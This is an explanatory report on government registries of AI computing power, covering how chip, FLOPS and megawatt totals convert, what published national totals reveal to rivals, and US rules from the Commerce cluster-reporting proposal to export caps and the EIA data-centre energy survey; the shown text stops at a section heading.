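# Government registries of AI computing power and the sensitivity of national totals

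## What a compute registry records and what a total can reveal

A compute registry is a government's or international body's record of who holds the hardware that runs artificial intelligence, where it is and how much there is. "Compute" means computing power. The hardware is mostly AI chips, which are processors designed for the bulk arithmetic of machine learning. Operators wire thousands of them together into clusters and house them in data centres. Governments have begun to collect this information, and some add up the amounts and publish a national total. The total includes no firm names, but it can still matter a good deal to a foreign government that wants to know how much AI the country can build and run.

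### Why governments count chips

AI developers use compute to train a model, and then use more of it every day to run the model for users, which is called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for governing AI through compute. It reports that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, and that basic measures of model performance improved smoothly as compute grew. A developer without the chips therefore cannot keep up at the frontier.

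Sastry and colleagues compare compute with the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and skilled staff) and find it the easiest to govern. A large cluster is hard to hide because it holds tens of thousands of chips, draws tens of megawatts and fills a building that needs permits and a grid connection. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Chips are separate units with rated speeds, so an official can count them. Few firms can make them. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that most data centres do a lot of ordinary computing that looks much like AI work from outside.

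*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a registry in which data centre operators register the chips they own and where those chips are. When chips are sold, the record is updated with the new owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a record that covers each chip from fabrication to destruction.

Scher and Thiergart think chips are a better target for a registry than buildings. They give the example of a group of 5,000 Nvidia H100s, the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Such a group needs only about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and a determined state might pool twenty such sites for one training run. More than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity at the time also went to work other than AI, so most of the buildings on a list would contain no AI chips.

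### Chips, operations per second and megawatts

Officials and analysts measure compute by number of chips, operations per second, or electrical power. They usually convert between these units using the H100 chip, which has a peak speed of about 0.99 PFLOPS (0.99 × 10^15 arithmetic operations per second) on 16-bit numbers. Its peak speed is twice as high on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much AI work.

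Data sheets often show an even higher speed. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, a specification sheet for users of its computing cluster, lists 1.98 PFLOPS at 16 bits and 3.96 at 8 bits. According to the page, both figures assume "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and the ordinary speeds, which engineers call "dense", are half as high. A ministry with 10,000 H100s could correctly publish a total of 9.9, 19.8 or 39.6 EFLOPS (1 EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS), depending on the number of bits and whether it assumed sparsity.

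Power takes more work to calculate. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, adds about 14 per cent for equipment outside the servers, which brings the figure to 1.453 kW. Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s comes to roughly 1.2 kW per chip. Cooling and electrical losses add to these figures.

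| 1,000 H100s expressed as | Figure |
|---|---|
| Speed, dense 16-bit | 0.99 EFLOPS |
| Speed, dense 8-bit | 1.98 EFLOPS |
| Power, at Scher and Thiergart's figure | about 1.2 MW |
| IT capacity (power for the computing equipment), at Epoch AI's wattage | 1.45 MW |
| Power for the whole site, if cooling and losses add 10 to 70 per cent | 1.6 to 2.5 MW |

Real fleets mix several kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. These are rated speeds, and real performance can differ substantially. The number of H100e that a given amount of power can support also depends on the age of the fleet. With 100 MW of IT capacity, a site could hold about 69,000 H100e of H100s or 121,000 H100e of Nvidia's newer GB200s, each of which counts as 2.53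 H100e and needs 2.09 kW.

A reader who can guess the mix of chips behind a total can convert it from one unit to another, such as from megawatts to chips. OpenAI put its capacity at about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and gave no chip count. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's purchases followed the pattern of Nvidia's sales and estimated from the power figure that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's cloud spending gave 1.64 million. So a country gains little secrecy by publishing its AI capacity in megawatts instead of chips. It gains much more by publishing one figure for all its data centres, because the reader must then guess what share of the power runs AI.

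The choice of unit also changes how fast a total appears to grow. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's electrical power roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power in H100e roughly quadrupled each year. For the wider stock of chips, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts one year's growth at 2.6 times in 8-bit speed and 4.6 times in the capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own.

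### Owned, located and rented capacity

"A country's compute" can mean the chips on its soil, the chips its firms own anywhere, or the chips its developers can use. Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips on its soil. Foreign cloud companies own 60,000 of them and rent them to customers elsewhere. Domestic firms own the other 40,000, plus 20,000 in a neighbouring state, and can use another 50,000 that they rent overseas. The country has 100,000 chips by location, 60,000 by ownership and 110,000 by use.

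According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the data centre Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

The best cross-border evidence comes from *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which uses public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States, some of them only planned. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects by number but 48 per cent by investment value. Investment is a rough proxy for compute, used because chip counts are public for few projects. The American share may be higher, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value.

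More than one government can count the same chip. A state has jurisdiction over equipment on its territory and may also claim jurisdiction over its own companies abroad. If the host country counts chips by location and the operator's home country counts them by ownership, both will include the chip in their totals, and anyone who adds the totals will count it twice.

The right total depends on the question. A power grid planner needs to know how many chips are on national soil, but estimating what a country's developers could train requires a count of the chips they can use. A hardware registry is worst at this second count, because a rental contract can begin or end without any chip changing owner or location.

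### Hiding a firm and hiding the total

A registry holds figures for each site and firm, from which a government can compute a national total. The possible readers are the regulator that collects the reports, other agencies of the same government, foreign governments and the public. The government can decide separately which levels of detail each reader sees. It might let its energy ministry see individual sites, give its allies the national total and give the public nothing.

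Figures at one level can reveal figures at another, though. Someone with the figures for every site can add them up to get the national total, and someone with the total and most of its parts can work out the remainder, a risk statisticians call subtraction. Keeping all the data inside the regulator is also risky. Sastry and colleagues warn that the collected reports would be "a uniquely attractive target" for commercial and state espionage, and that even a staff member moving from the regulator to a competing firm could have consequences. Firms have reason to care, because a rival who learns how much compute went into a model learns roughly what it would cost to match it.

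One reason officials may decline to publish a figure is to protect respondent confidentiality, meaning what a single firm or site reported. Imagine a region with two AI data centre companies, where the statistics office publishes a regional total of 50,000 chips. The company that owns 30,000 of them can subtract its own chips from the total and learn that its competitor owns 20,000. To prevent this, the office can merge the region with a larger neighbour, leave the figure out, or add random noise to it. Differential privacy is the formal version of adding noise, with the amount set so that no single report changes the published figure by much.

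The other is the sensitivity of the total, which is the harm that publishing a correct total could cause even if nobody can recover a single firm's report from it. For example, suppose 400 firms in a country under a chip embargo hold about 1,000 chips each. The government published a total of 390,000 chips last year and publishes 400,000 this year. The states behind the embargo learn from the small increase that it is working, even though no firm's secrets have been revealed.

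Methods that protect individual firms' figures do almost nothing to conceal the national total. Noise large enough to obscure one firm's 1,000 chips changes a total of 400,000 by perhaps a fraction of a per cent. Statisticians intend this, because they want the total to stay useful. A government that wants to protect the total has to withhold it, delay it, round it very coarsely or release a weaker statement, such as that it is below an agreed limit.

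In a concentrated industry, the two concerns overlap. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In a country where one company owns nearly all the compute, the national total is roughly the figure that company reported.

### What a true total is worth

Training capacity is the most obvious thing a rival could work out from a national total. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run on its list, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If chips run at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, to allow for time lost to communication and faults, a country with a million H100s could repeat that run in about two weeks, and a country with 100,000 would need nearly five months. These are best cases because they assume that one project uses every chip in the country. The chips normally belong to many owners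 and spend much of their time on inference. OpenAI, for example, split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research, including training.

A rival that knows roughly how many chips a country's factories produce can also subtract them from the growth in the country's total to estimate how many came from abroad, including smuggled ones. Two totals a year apart give a growth rate, which the rival can compare with the world's. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), about tripled in 2025, so if a country's stock only doubled that year, its share of the world's compute fell.

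American analysts already compare national computing power when they argue about export controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that with a complete ban on chip exports in 2026 and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China. If the United States instead approved sales of one Nvidia chip, the B30A, the advantage would shrink to less than four times. These forecasts rest on assumptions about production and sales, and both governments could check them against an accurate Chinese total published each year.

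A published total helps a rival less the more the rival already knows. In most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, the top of the interval is about twice the bottom. Where outsiders can already estimate that closely, an official figure narrows the range but seldom overturns the estimate. However, Richardson and colleagues found when assembling their dataset that some states deliberately underreport their computing projects, which leaves gaps in the public record, especially for China. A true total from such a country would help a rival far more, so that country's government has more reason to withhold it.

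A national total also becomes less useful to a rival as it ages. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of AI capability to about a third each year. By that estimate, 100,000 chips can do next year what took 300,000 this year, so a rival with an old total has to guess how much the algorithms have improved as well as how many chips have been added.

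There are still serious reasons to publish a national total. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments need to see how compute is growing to anticipate problems, much as climate policy relies on forecasts of warming. They add that accurate figures on compute use help to weigh AI's environmental impact against its benefits. A legislature that subsidises data centres could also use a published total to check what the money bought. For most of this planning, though, only the government needs to see the figures.

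A registry can build trust between states only if foreign governments can read it. Sastry and colleagues cite the "missile gap" of the Cold War as a precedent, when mistaken American estimates of Soviet missile strength created dangerous political pressure to expand the American arsenal. Heavy investment in compute could feed the same kind of suspicion if other states can't see what it is for. They think more transparency could ease the race, and they discuss an international chip registry as one possible measure, but they add that transparency could make a race worse in some cases.

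An honest total can calm rivals that overestimate a state's compute, as the truth would have calmed the Americans when they overestimated the Soviet missile force during the "missile gap". But it would alarm rivals that underestimate the state's compute, and a state that is weaker than its rivals believe may prefer to leave the error uncorrected. So the states whose compute is most misjudged may be the least willing to publish a total. Rivals may also doubt a total published without evidence. A rival that suspects it is false will want to inspect data centres or count chips, which would expose the sites and firms the government had concealed by publishing only a total.

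## US Commerce Department reporting rules for computing clusters and chip exports

American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so even a purely American registry would cover a large part of it. In 2024, the federal government began to build a record of the largest clusters through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of sensitive technology and surveys the industries that supply the armed forces. The effort stalled in January 2025, when a new president took office. But the bureau's export rules also require companies to report quantities of chips, which add up to parts of a national total.

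### The 2023 order and the proposed cluster rule

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development of AI. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety. It also told the department to require a report from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". The report had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, which are the basic entries of a compute registry.

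The bureau started on 26 January 2024 with a mandatory survey of companies it believed were developing such models or planning to. It called the survey a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the press release for the permanent rule it proposed that September.

The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have required a company to notify the bureau of any training run using more than 10^26 operations. A company would also have had to report "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and machines connected by links faster than 300 Gbit/s. It would have had to report plans to do either within the next six months as well. Notices would have been due by email on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The bureau would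 then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The bureau would have learned little more from the email than that a cluster existed or was planned. The details would have come in the answers to its questions. The draft required those questions to cover training activities and their security, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the results of safety tests, and other matters of safety or national security. Location and total computing power are not on that list and appear only in the bureau's introduction, where it restates the order. The bureau could have asked about them anyway because the list was open-ended, and the order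 required it to collect them. Without the order, the same wording would have let the bureau decide whether to collect the registry's central entries.

The draft was also vague about existing clusters. The order covered anyone who "possessed" one, but the draft tied reporting to an event. Under a literal reading, a firm that had finished a huge cluster the year before and hadn't expanded it would have had nothing to report, although the introduction suggests that the bureau meant to include such firms.

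The reporting duty would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law (including their foreign branches) and individuals in the United States. An American company would have had to report a cluster that its branch ran in Norway, while a foreign company with a cluster in Texas and no American subsidiary might not have had to report it. A total built from these reports would have been closer to a count by ownership than by location.

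### How big a cluster had to be

The draft measured peak speed "without sparsity", which rules out the inflated figures on data sheets, but it named no number format. A cluster needed about 101,000 H100s to reach the limit of 10^20 at the chip's 16-bit speed, but only about 50,500 at its 8-bit speed. A company with 70,000 H100s in one cluster could therefore have argued that it was under the limit, although the words "theoretical maximum" favour the 8-bit count.

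The earlier provisional definition in Executive Order 14110 was even looser. It did not mention sparsity, and about 25,000 H100s would have met it at the chip's highest advertised speed. The order also set the link speed at 100 Gbit/s and counted only machines in a single data centre. The bureau raised the link speed and dropped the single-building condition, so several buildings with fast enough links could count as one cluster.

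The thresholds for clusters and training runs are fairly consistent with each other. If its chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a cluster exactly at the limit completes a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that reporting would take the new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. It added that all or virtually all models then in use had needed fewer operations than the training threshold.

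A fixed threshold covers smaller sites as chips improve. About 20,000 of Nvidia's GB200s would reach 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision with about 42 MW of IT capacity, while enough H100s to match them would need 73 MW. The bureau would therefore have had to keep raising the threshold to cover only the largest sites, and the order required it to update the figure.

The threshold applied to each cluster separately, which was the larger problem for anyone who wanted a national total. A company with ten unconnected clusters of 40,000 H100s each would have owned 400,000 chips and reported none of them. The 5,000-chip groups that Scher and Thiergart worry about would have fallen far below the threshold unless fast links joined them. The rule suited a government that wanted to know who could train a frontier model, but adding up the reports would have given only the combined size of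 the biggest clusters, which could be well below the country's total.

### Confidentiality under the Defense Production Act

The bureau based the rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support the national defence. The bureau reasoned that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that more capable models would improve all these products. It concluded that the government needed to know how many companies had the hardware to build such models, in case it had to stimulate the models' development.

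Section 705 of the same law forbids the government from publishing or disclosing the answers unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. The bureau promised this protection for everything companies submitted under the rule, called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

This gives respondents strong confidentiality. The proposal did not discuss whether the bureau could publish a sum of the answers, but with at most 15 respondents, each firm could have subtracted its own figure from a published total to learn about the others. At the start, protecting the firms would therefore probably have meant withholding the total. If the number of respondents had grown to several hundred, that reason would have weakened, and the bureau would have had to decide whether the total was sensitive in its own right.

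Section 705 gives little guidance on whether to publish the information. It makes secrecy the default and requires the president to consider only whether secrecy does harm. Nobody has to show that publication would help a foreign rival. The bureau's analysis is still meant to inform other agencies, such as the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA, which request its industrial surveys.

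### Comments on the proposal

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, made the fullest case for going further. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), it asked the bureau to create a registry of large collections of advanced chips in the United States, down to the individual processors. Data centres would report and regularly update the models, numbers and combined computing power of their chips. Chip makers would report large sales and name the buyers. Buyers with large clusters would also report large purchases, which would help the bureau track resold chips.

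The bureau could then have compared chip makers' sales with data centres' holdings, and a large gap would have suggested unreported chips. Chaudhry calls this a first cross-check. A second would come later from mechanisms on the chips that could confirm roughly where each one was and perhaps how its owner had used it. This plan would have fixed the proposed rule's main weakness as a source of totals, because data centres would have had to report their chips even if no single cluster reached 10^20 operations per second. It would also have put far more detail in one government database, creating the espionage target that Sastry and colleagues warn about.

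The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, was more critical. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* agreed that data on the AI industry would help the government understand the country's capabilities and vulnerabilities, but objected to using compute as the trigger for reporting. The center argued that a model trained with a great deal of compute may be harmless and a more efficient one dangerous, so the bureau should use measured performance instead, as draft guidance from the government's AI Safety Institute did. It also argued that open-source projects often have no clear owner, and that questions about who owns and protects the weights would burden informal contributors.

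Both objections have some force against reporting training runs but much less against reporting clusters. A cluster has no test score, and its computing power is what a registry is meant to record. Informal groups of volunteers also don't usually own 50,000 H100s. The Center for Data Innovation did not object to counting hardware itself.

### Constitutional limits on compelled reporting

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines how far the US Constitution lets the government compel reports about compute. Its main example is a different Commerce Department proposal, from January 2024. That proposal would have required cloud companies to report the names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses of foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

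The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Lu argues that cloud customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect privacy even though the data is stored on someone else's machines. If the government made the cloud company inspect that data, it could be carrying out an unconstitutional search. Records of how much compute a customer used have weaker protection. They may fall under the third-party doctrine, which says that people generally lose their expectation of privacy in information they hand to a business.

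The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Lu separates objective figures, such as the processing power used or the length of a training run, from subjective judgments. The government can probably require companies to report the figures. Its legal position is weaker if it makes a company assess whether a customer's model could be dangerous, and weaker still if it makes the company write software to decrypt customers' data, because courts may treat code as a form of expression.

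By this reasoning, the cluster report was about as safe from legal challenge as a compelled report can be, because the owner would have given figures about its own hardware without opening any customer's files. The draft's questions about safety tests and about "risks that present concerns to U.S. national security" are closer to the judgments that Lu thinks are vulnerable. A company might therefore have challenged those questions and still had to report its chips.

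A company could also have argued that the rule exceeded the bureau's statutory power. The bureau relied on a power to obtain information for "industry studies", and quarterly reports with no end date are arguably ongoing regulation that goes beyond a study. The bureau would presumably have answered that AI changes too fast for a single survey, since it described the rule as an "ongoing assessment" of the industry.

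President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had turned its proposal into a final rule, so no court had to settle these questions. Three days later he signed another order that, as Lu notes, left officials to assess which parts of the old policy to keep. It is unclear whether the department ever formally withdrew the cluster proposal. The revocation removed the instruction to collect cluster reports but did not repeal the Defense Production Act, so a president could order a new survey on the same legal theory.

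### The diffusion rule and its country caps

Five days before that revocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security had published a much more ambitious rule on chip exports, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. It revised the export controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of some advanced models. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by group of countries. For many countries that were neither close allies nor under an American arms embargo, it set a national cap of 790 million units of "total processing performance".

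The bureau measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak dense speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at both 16 and 8 bits, because halving the number of bits doubles its speed. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity that the bureau left in the cluster rule. Dividing 790 million by 15,800 gives 50,000 H100s for a whole country, almost exactly the number that would have made a single American cluster reportable under the 8-bit reading of that rule.

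| Threshold or cap | In the rule's own unit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable cluster, 2024 proposal | 10^20 operations per second | about 101,000 at 16 bits, 50,500 at 8 bits |
| National cap, diffusion rule | 790 million TPP | about 50,000 |
| Advance notice of a shipment, diffusion rule | 3.2 million TPP | about 200 |
| Remote access for Chinese companies, November 2026 rule | 12 million TPP | about 760 |

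Officials applying a national cap have to keep a running total for each country, and the diffusion rule gave them several sources for it. Exporters would have needed licences. They would also have had to notify the bureau before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, according to a summary on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish notes for clients. Some data centre companies could have become "validated end users", which would have let them receive chips without a licence for each shipment if they met further conditions. The bureau would have depended on the companies' own records for those chips.

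Even if the bureau had kept its ledger secret, the way it applied the caps could also have revealed the totals. If it had told an exporter planning a large sale that the destination had 10,000 H100s' worth left under its cap, the exporter would have known that the country had already used about 40,000. If it had refused the sale because the cap was full, it would have revealed almost the whole figure.

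None of this happened, because the caps never came into operation. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and American allies, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when the bureau formally rescinded it and confirmed never having enforced it. In the meantime, an older rule still required licences for chips going to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in its guidance.

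### Chip sales to China and the American total

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau, and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, and the applicant must meet several conditions.

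One of these requires the applicant to compile a national total of the units of the chip that have gone to commercial customers in the United States for use there. The applicant must also show that exports of the same chip to China and Macau will come to no more than half of that total, measured in TPP since American shipments began. If American customers have received 400,000 units, customers in China and Macau may receive 200,000 in all, and the ceiling rises as American sales grow. The applicant must also state the chip's peak power consumption, so officials can convert the unit count into megawatts.

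An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips match their description, but it does not count the units sold in the United States. The bureau relies on the applicant's figures for those counts and may check them by any method it thinks appropriate.

These reports give the American government a domestic total that includes chips in small clusters, which the cluster rule would have missed. However, they cover only the models that exporters want to sell to China. A GB200 has a TPP of about 40,000, nearly twice the limit, so the reports exclude the newest and fastest American chips. The total also counts all shipments since launch, and some of those chips will have failed or been retired.

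The 50 per cent limit also lets China infer the minimum number of H200s that American customers have received. If the Chinese government can count the H200s that enter the country legally and finds 150,000, it knows that American customers have received at least 300,000, even if the bureau never publishes the American figure. The inference covers only one model of chip, and Nvidia's sales figures may already imply a better estimate, but it shows how a published ratio can reveal part of a confidential total.

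### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, rescinded the diffusion rule and introduced new controls. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if certain reporting requirements are met. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must do this reporting.

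Exports exempt from licensing are normally missing from the records, and in these five countries the gap could be large, since American cloud companies build many of the data centres abroad. If the required reports state quantities, the bureau can add them to the licensed shipments and estimate how many advanced chips each country legally receives.

The rule also extends licensing to data centres anywhere that supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that the bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent American chips in a third country without appearing in the licensing records as their user. Data centres now need a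 licence once the access exceeds 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, at one site or across several linked ones. There is an exception for the recommendation systems of online retailers and social media companies. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

This brings some rented capacity into a system that had recorded only the movement of hardware, but smaller rentals stay outside it. For example, a hundred unlinked data centres could each supply 700 H100s to Chinese customers, 70,000 chips in all, without needing this licence. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the machines that serve such customers from the rest.

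### How licence records become a national total

Suppose exporters apply to send 60,000 H100s to one of the five countries. The bureau approves 45,000, and 30,000 arrive in the first year. Exporters also report sending 25,000 to American cloud companies there under the exemption. An official can add the arrivals to get a national total of 55,000 chips, although no one set out to compile one. Counting the 45,000 approved chips instead of the 30,000 that arrived would give 70,000, so the official needs shipment records as well as licences.

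Even the better figure would omit smuggled chips, chips from non-American suppliers outside the licensing system, and most chips already in place before the rule. It would also keep counting chips that had broken down or left the country, unless someone reported the change. It would be most useful for measuring year-to-year growth.

The current rules cover fewer countries than the diffusion rule would have. That rule's worldwide licence requirement could have shown officials where advanced American chips were going in most of the world. The November rule restored the older list of countries to which exports need a licence, which includes China and other states that raise security or weapons concerns, and added the five new ones. Chips can go to most of Europe without a licence, so licensing produces no comparable count there. Within the United States, the government has the sales totals from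 the January rule but no list of sites. Another department's energy survey approaches the domestic count through electricity use.

Other agencies, usually the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, review licence applications alongside the Bureau of Industry and Security. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, applications are confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release is in the national interest, but the congressional committees responsible for export controls can request them. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the November rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

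The importing country has no automatic right to see these records. Unless Malaysia keeps its own count, US officials could know more than the Malaysian government about how many advanced chips are entering Malaysia. Even if Malaysia declined to publish a national total, it would have no control over the one the United States can compile.

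## The US data centre energy survey and the protection of firms in published statistics

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency inside the US Department of Energy, plans to ask every data centre above a modest size how much energy it uses. EIA is interested in electricity and has no role in export control. But AI chips use so much electricity that the survey would come closer to a domestic compute registry than anything the Commerce Department now collects. EIA also plans to publish national totals, whereas the Defense Production Act would have kept the Commerce Department's cluster reports secret by default.

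Today's national figures are estimates. The Department of Energy estimated that data centres used about 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028 (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory does the department's modelling without a survey of sites. For the laboratory's latest update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) took their input data from three commercial research firms and asked equipment makers and data centre owners to comment on their assumptions.

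### From voluntary pilots to Form EIA-872

EIA started with three voluntary pilot studies to test its questions, and announced them on 25 March (EIA 2026). It had identified 196 companies operating data centres in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. Companies in the two states were to answer online, and those around the capital in face-to-face interviews. EIA asked each company to report on at least one site in its region. A company with twelve sites could report on only one, so the answers would not add up to a regional total.

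On the day of the announcement, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley wrote to EIA in support of a compulsory annual survey. In the letter, which Warren's office released, they argued that the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 already lets EIA demand data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption".

Tristan Abbey, EIA's administrator, replied on 9 April that the agency was running the pilots under a general clearance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that approves federal questionnaires (EIA, 2026). This clearance covers only voluntary questionnaires. A second round would follow in at least three more states, and EIA expected to finish both rounds by 30 September. It then planned to develop a mandatory survey. The pilot answers would not count as official statistics, but EIA could use them in published research.

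A week later Warren's office announced the reply under the title *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). The title was premature, since Abbey had written only that EIA "currently" planned to develop such a survey.

EIA formally proposed the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, Form EIA-872, in a Federal Register notice on 27 November 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the form would go to every American data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. EIA expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year, starting in 2027 with data for the previous year. It estimates that the forms will take 12,200 hours in all, or just under nine hours each. That is a small fraction of the time the Commerce Department expected each company to spend on its cluster reports, so EIA's questionnaire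 will presumably be much less demanding.

EIA has not yet said whether companies must answer, and its notice leaves this open, as Voltgrid News observes. EIA's survey of manufacturers is compulsory, but its long-running survey of commercial buildings, which belongs to the same programme as the new form, is voluntary. Whether replies are compulsory matters a good deal for the accuracy of the total. EIA can estimate the energy use of a missing 3 MW site from hundreds of similar sites, but it has no similar company to estimate from when a company with a fifth of the country's data centre load fails to reply.

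EIA has not published the list of questions either. It says in its notice only that it will collect data on energy consumption and related "physical and operational characteristics". The pilots give some idea of what those could include. EIA asked about annual electricity use, on-site power generation, and the data centre's type, floor area, year of construction, cooling and servers, though each company received only some of the questions. By late November Voltgrid News had found no published results.

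The public can comment until 26 January 2027. EIA must then send the form to OMB and open a second comment period of 30 days. For an unrelated request, EIA's *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments* (2026), ten weeks passed between the first notice and the second, even though nobody had commented on the first. A form that affects most of the technology industry will probably draw many comments, so approval before March looks unlikely.

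### From electricity to chips

The survey's 1 MW threshold is much lower than the one in the Commerce Department's cluster proposal. At Epoch AI's figure for power per H100, 1 MW of computing equipment supports about 690 H100s, while the proposal would have started at about 50,500, or 73 MW. EIA's survey would easily cover an unconnected cluster of 40,000 H100s, which needs about 58 MW and which the proposal would have missed.

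EIA also defines a site broadly. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the proposal, the definition covers separate buildings and clearly marked parts of buildings that house servers, storage and network equipment, together with their backup power and cooling. It also covers a campus of several buildings that share power and cooling. An operator therefore couldn't avoid the survey by splitting a large campus into many small halls.

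The survey would measure energy, however, and estimating the number of chips from energy use requires several guesses. Suppose a site draws 10 MW on average over the year. Part of that goes to cooling and electrical losses. Engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. With a PUE of 1.25, the equipment gets 8 MW. The site then has about 5,500 H100s if all the equipment is H100 servers running at full load, and more if the chips are idle half the time.

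An analyst may already know from press reports that a single site does AI work, but for the whole country the AI share is the biggest unknown. Suppose EIA published an average national draw of 30 GW and a PUE of 1.25, which leaves 24 GW for computing equipment. The country would be running the equivalent of about 3.3 million H100s if AI accounts for 20 per cent of that, and 6.6 million if it accounts for 40 per cent, so the number of chips would be uncertain by a factor of two even with an exact official total.

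The questions about servers could remove most of this uncertainty. EIA asked about "server metrics" in the pilots, but it has not yet said whether the final form will ask how much power goes to servers with AI chips. For anyone worried about what foreign governments can learn, that question is the most important on the form. If EIA asks it and publishes the sum, it will have produced a national total of AI compute in megawatts.

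### What the confidentiality law protects

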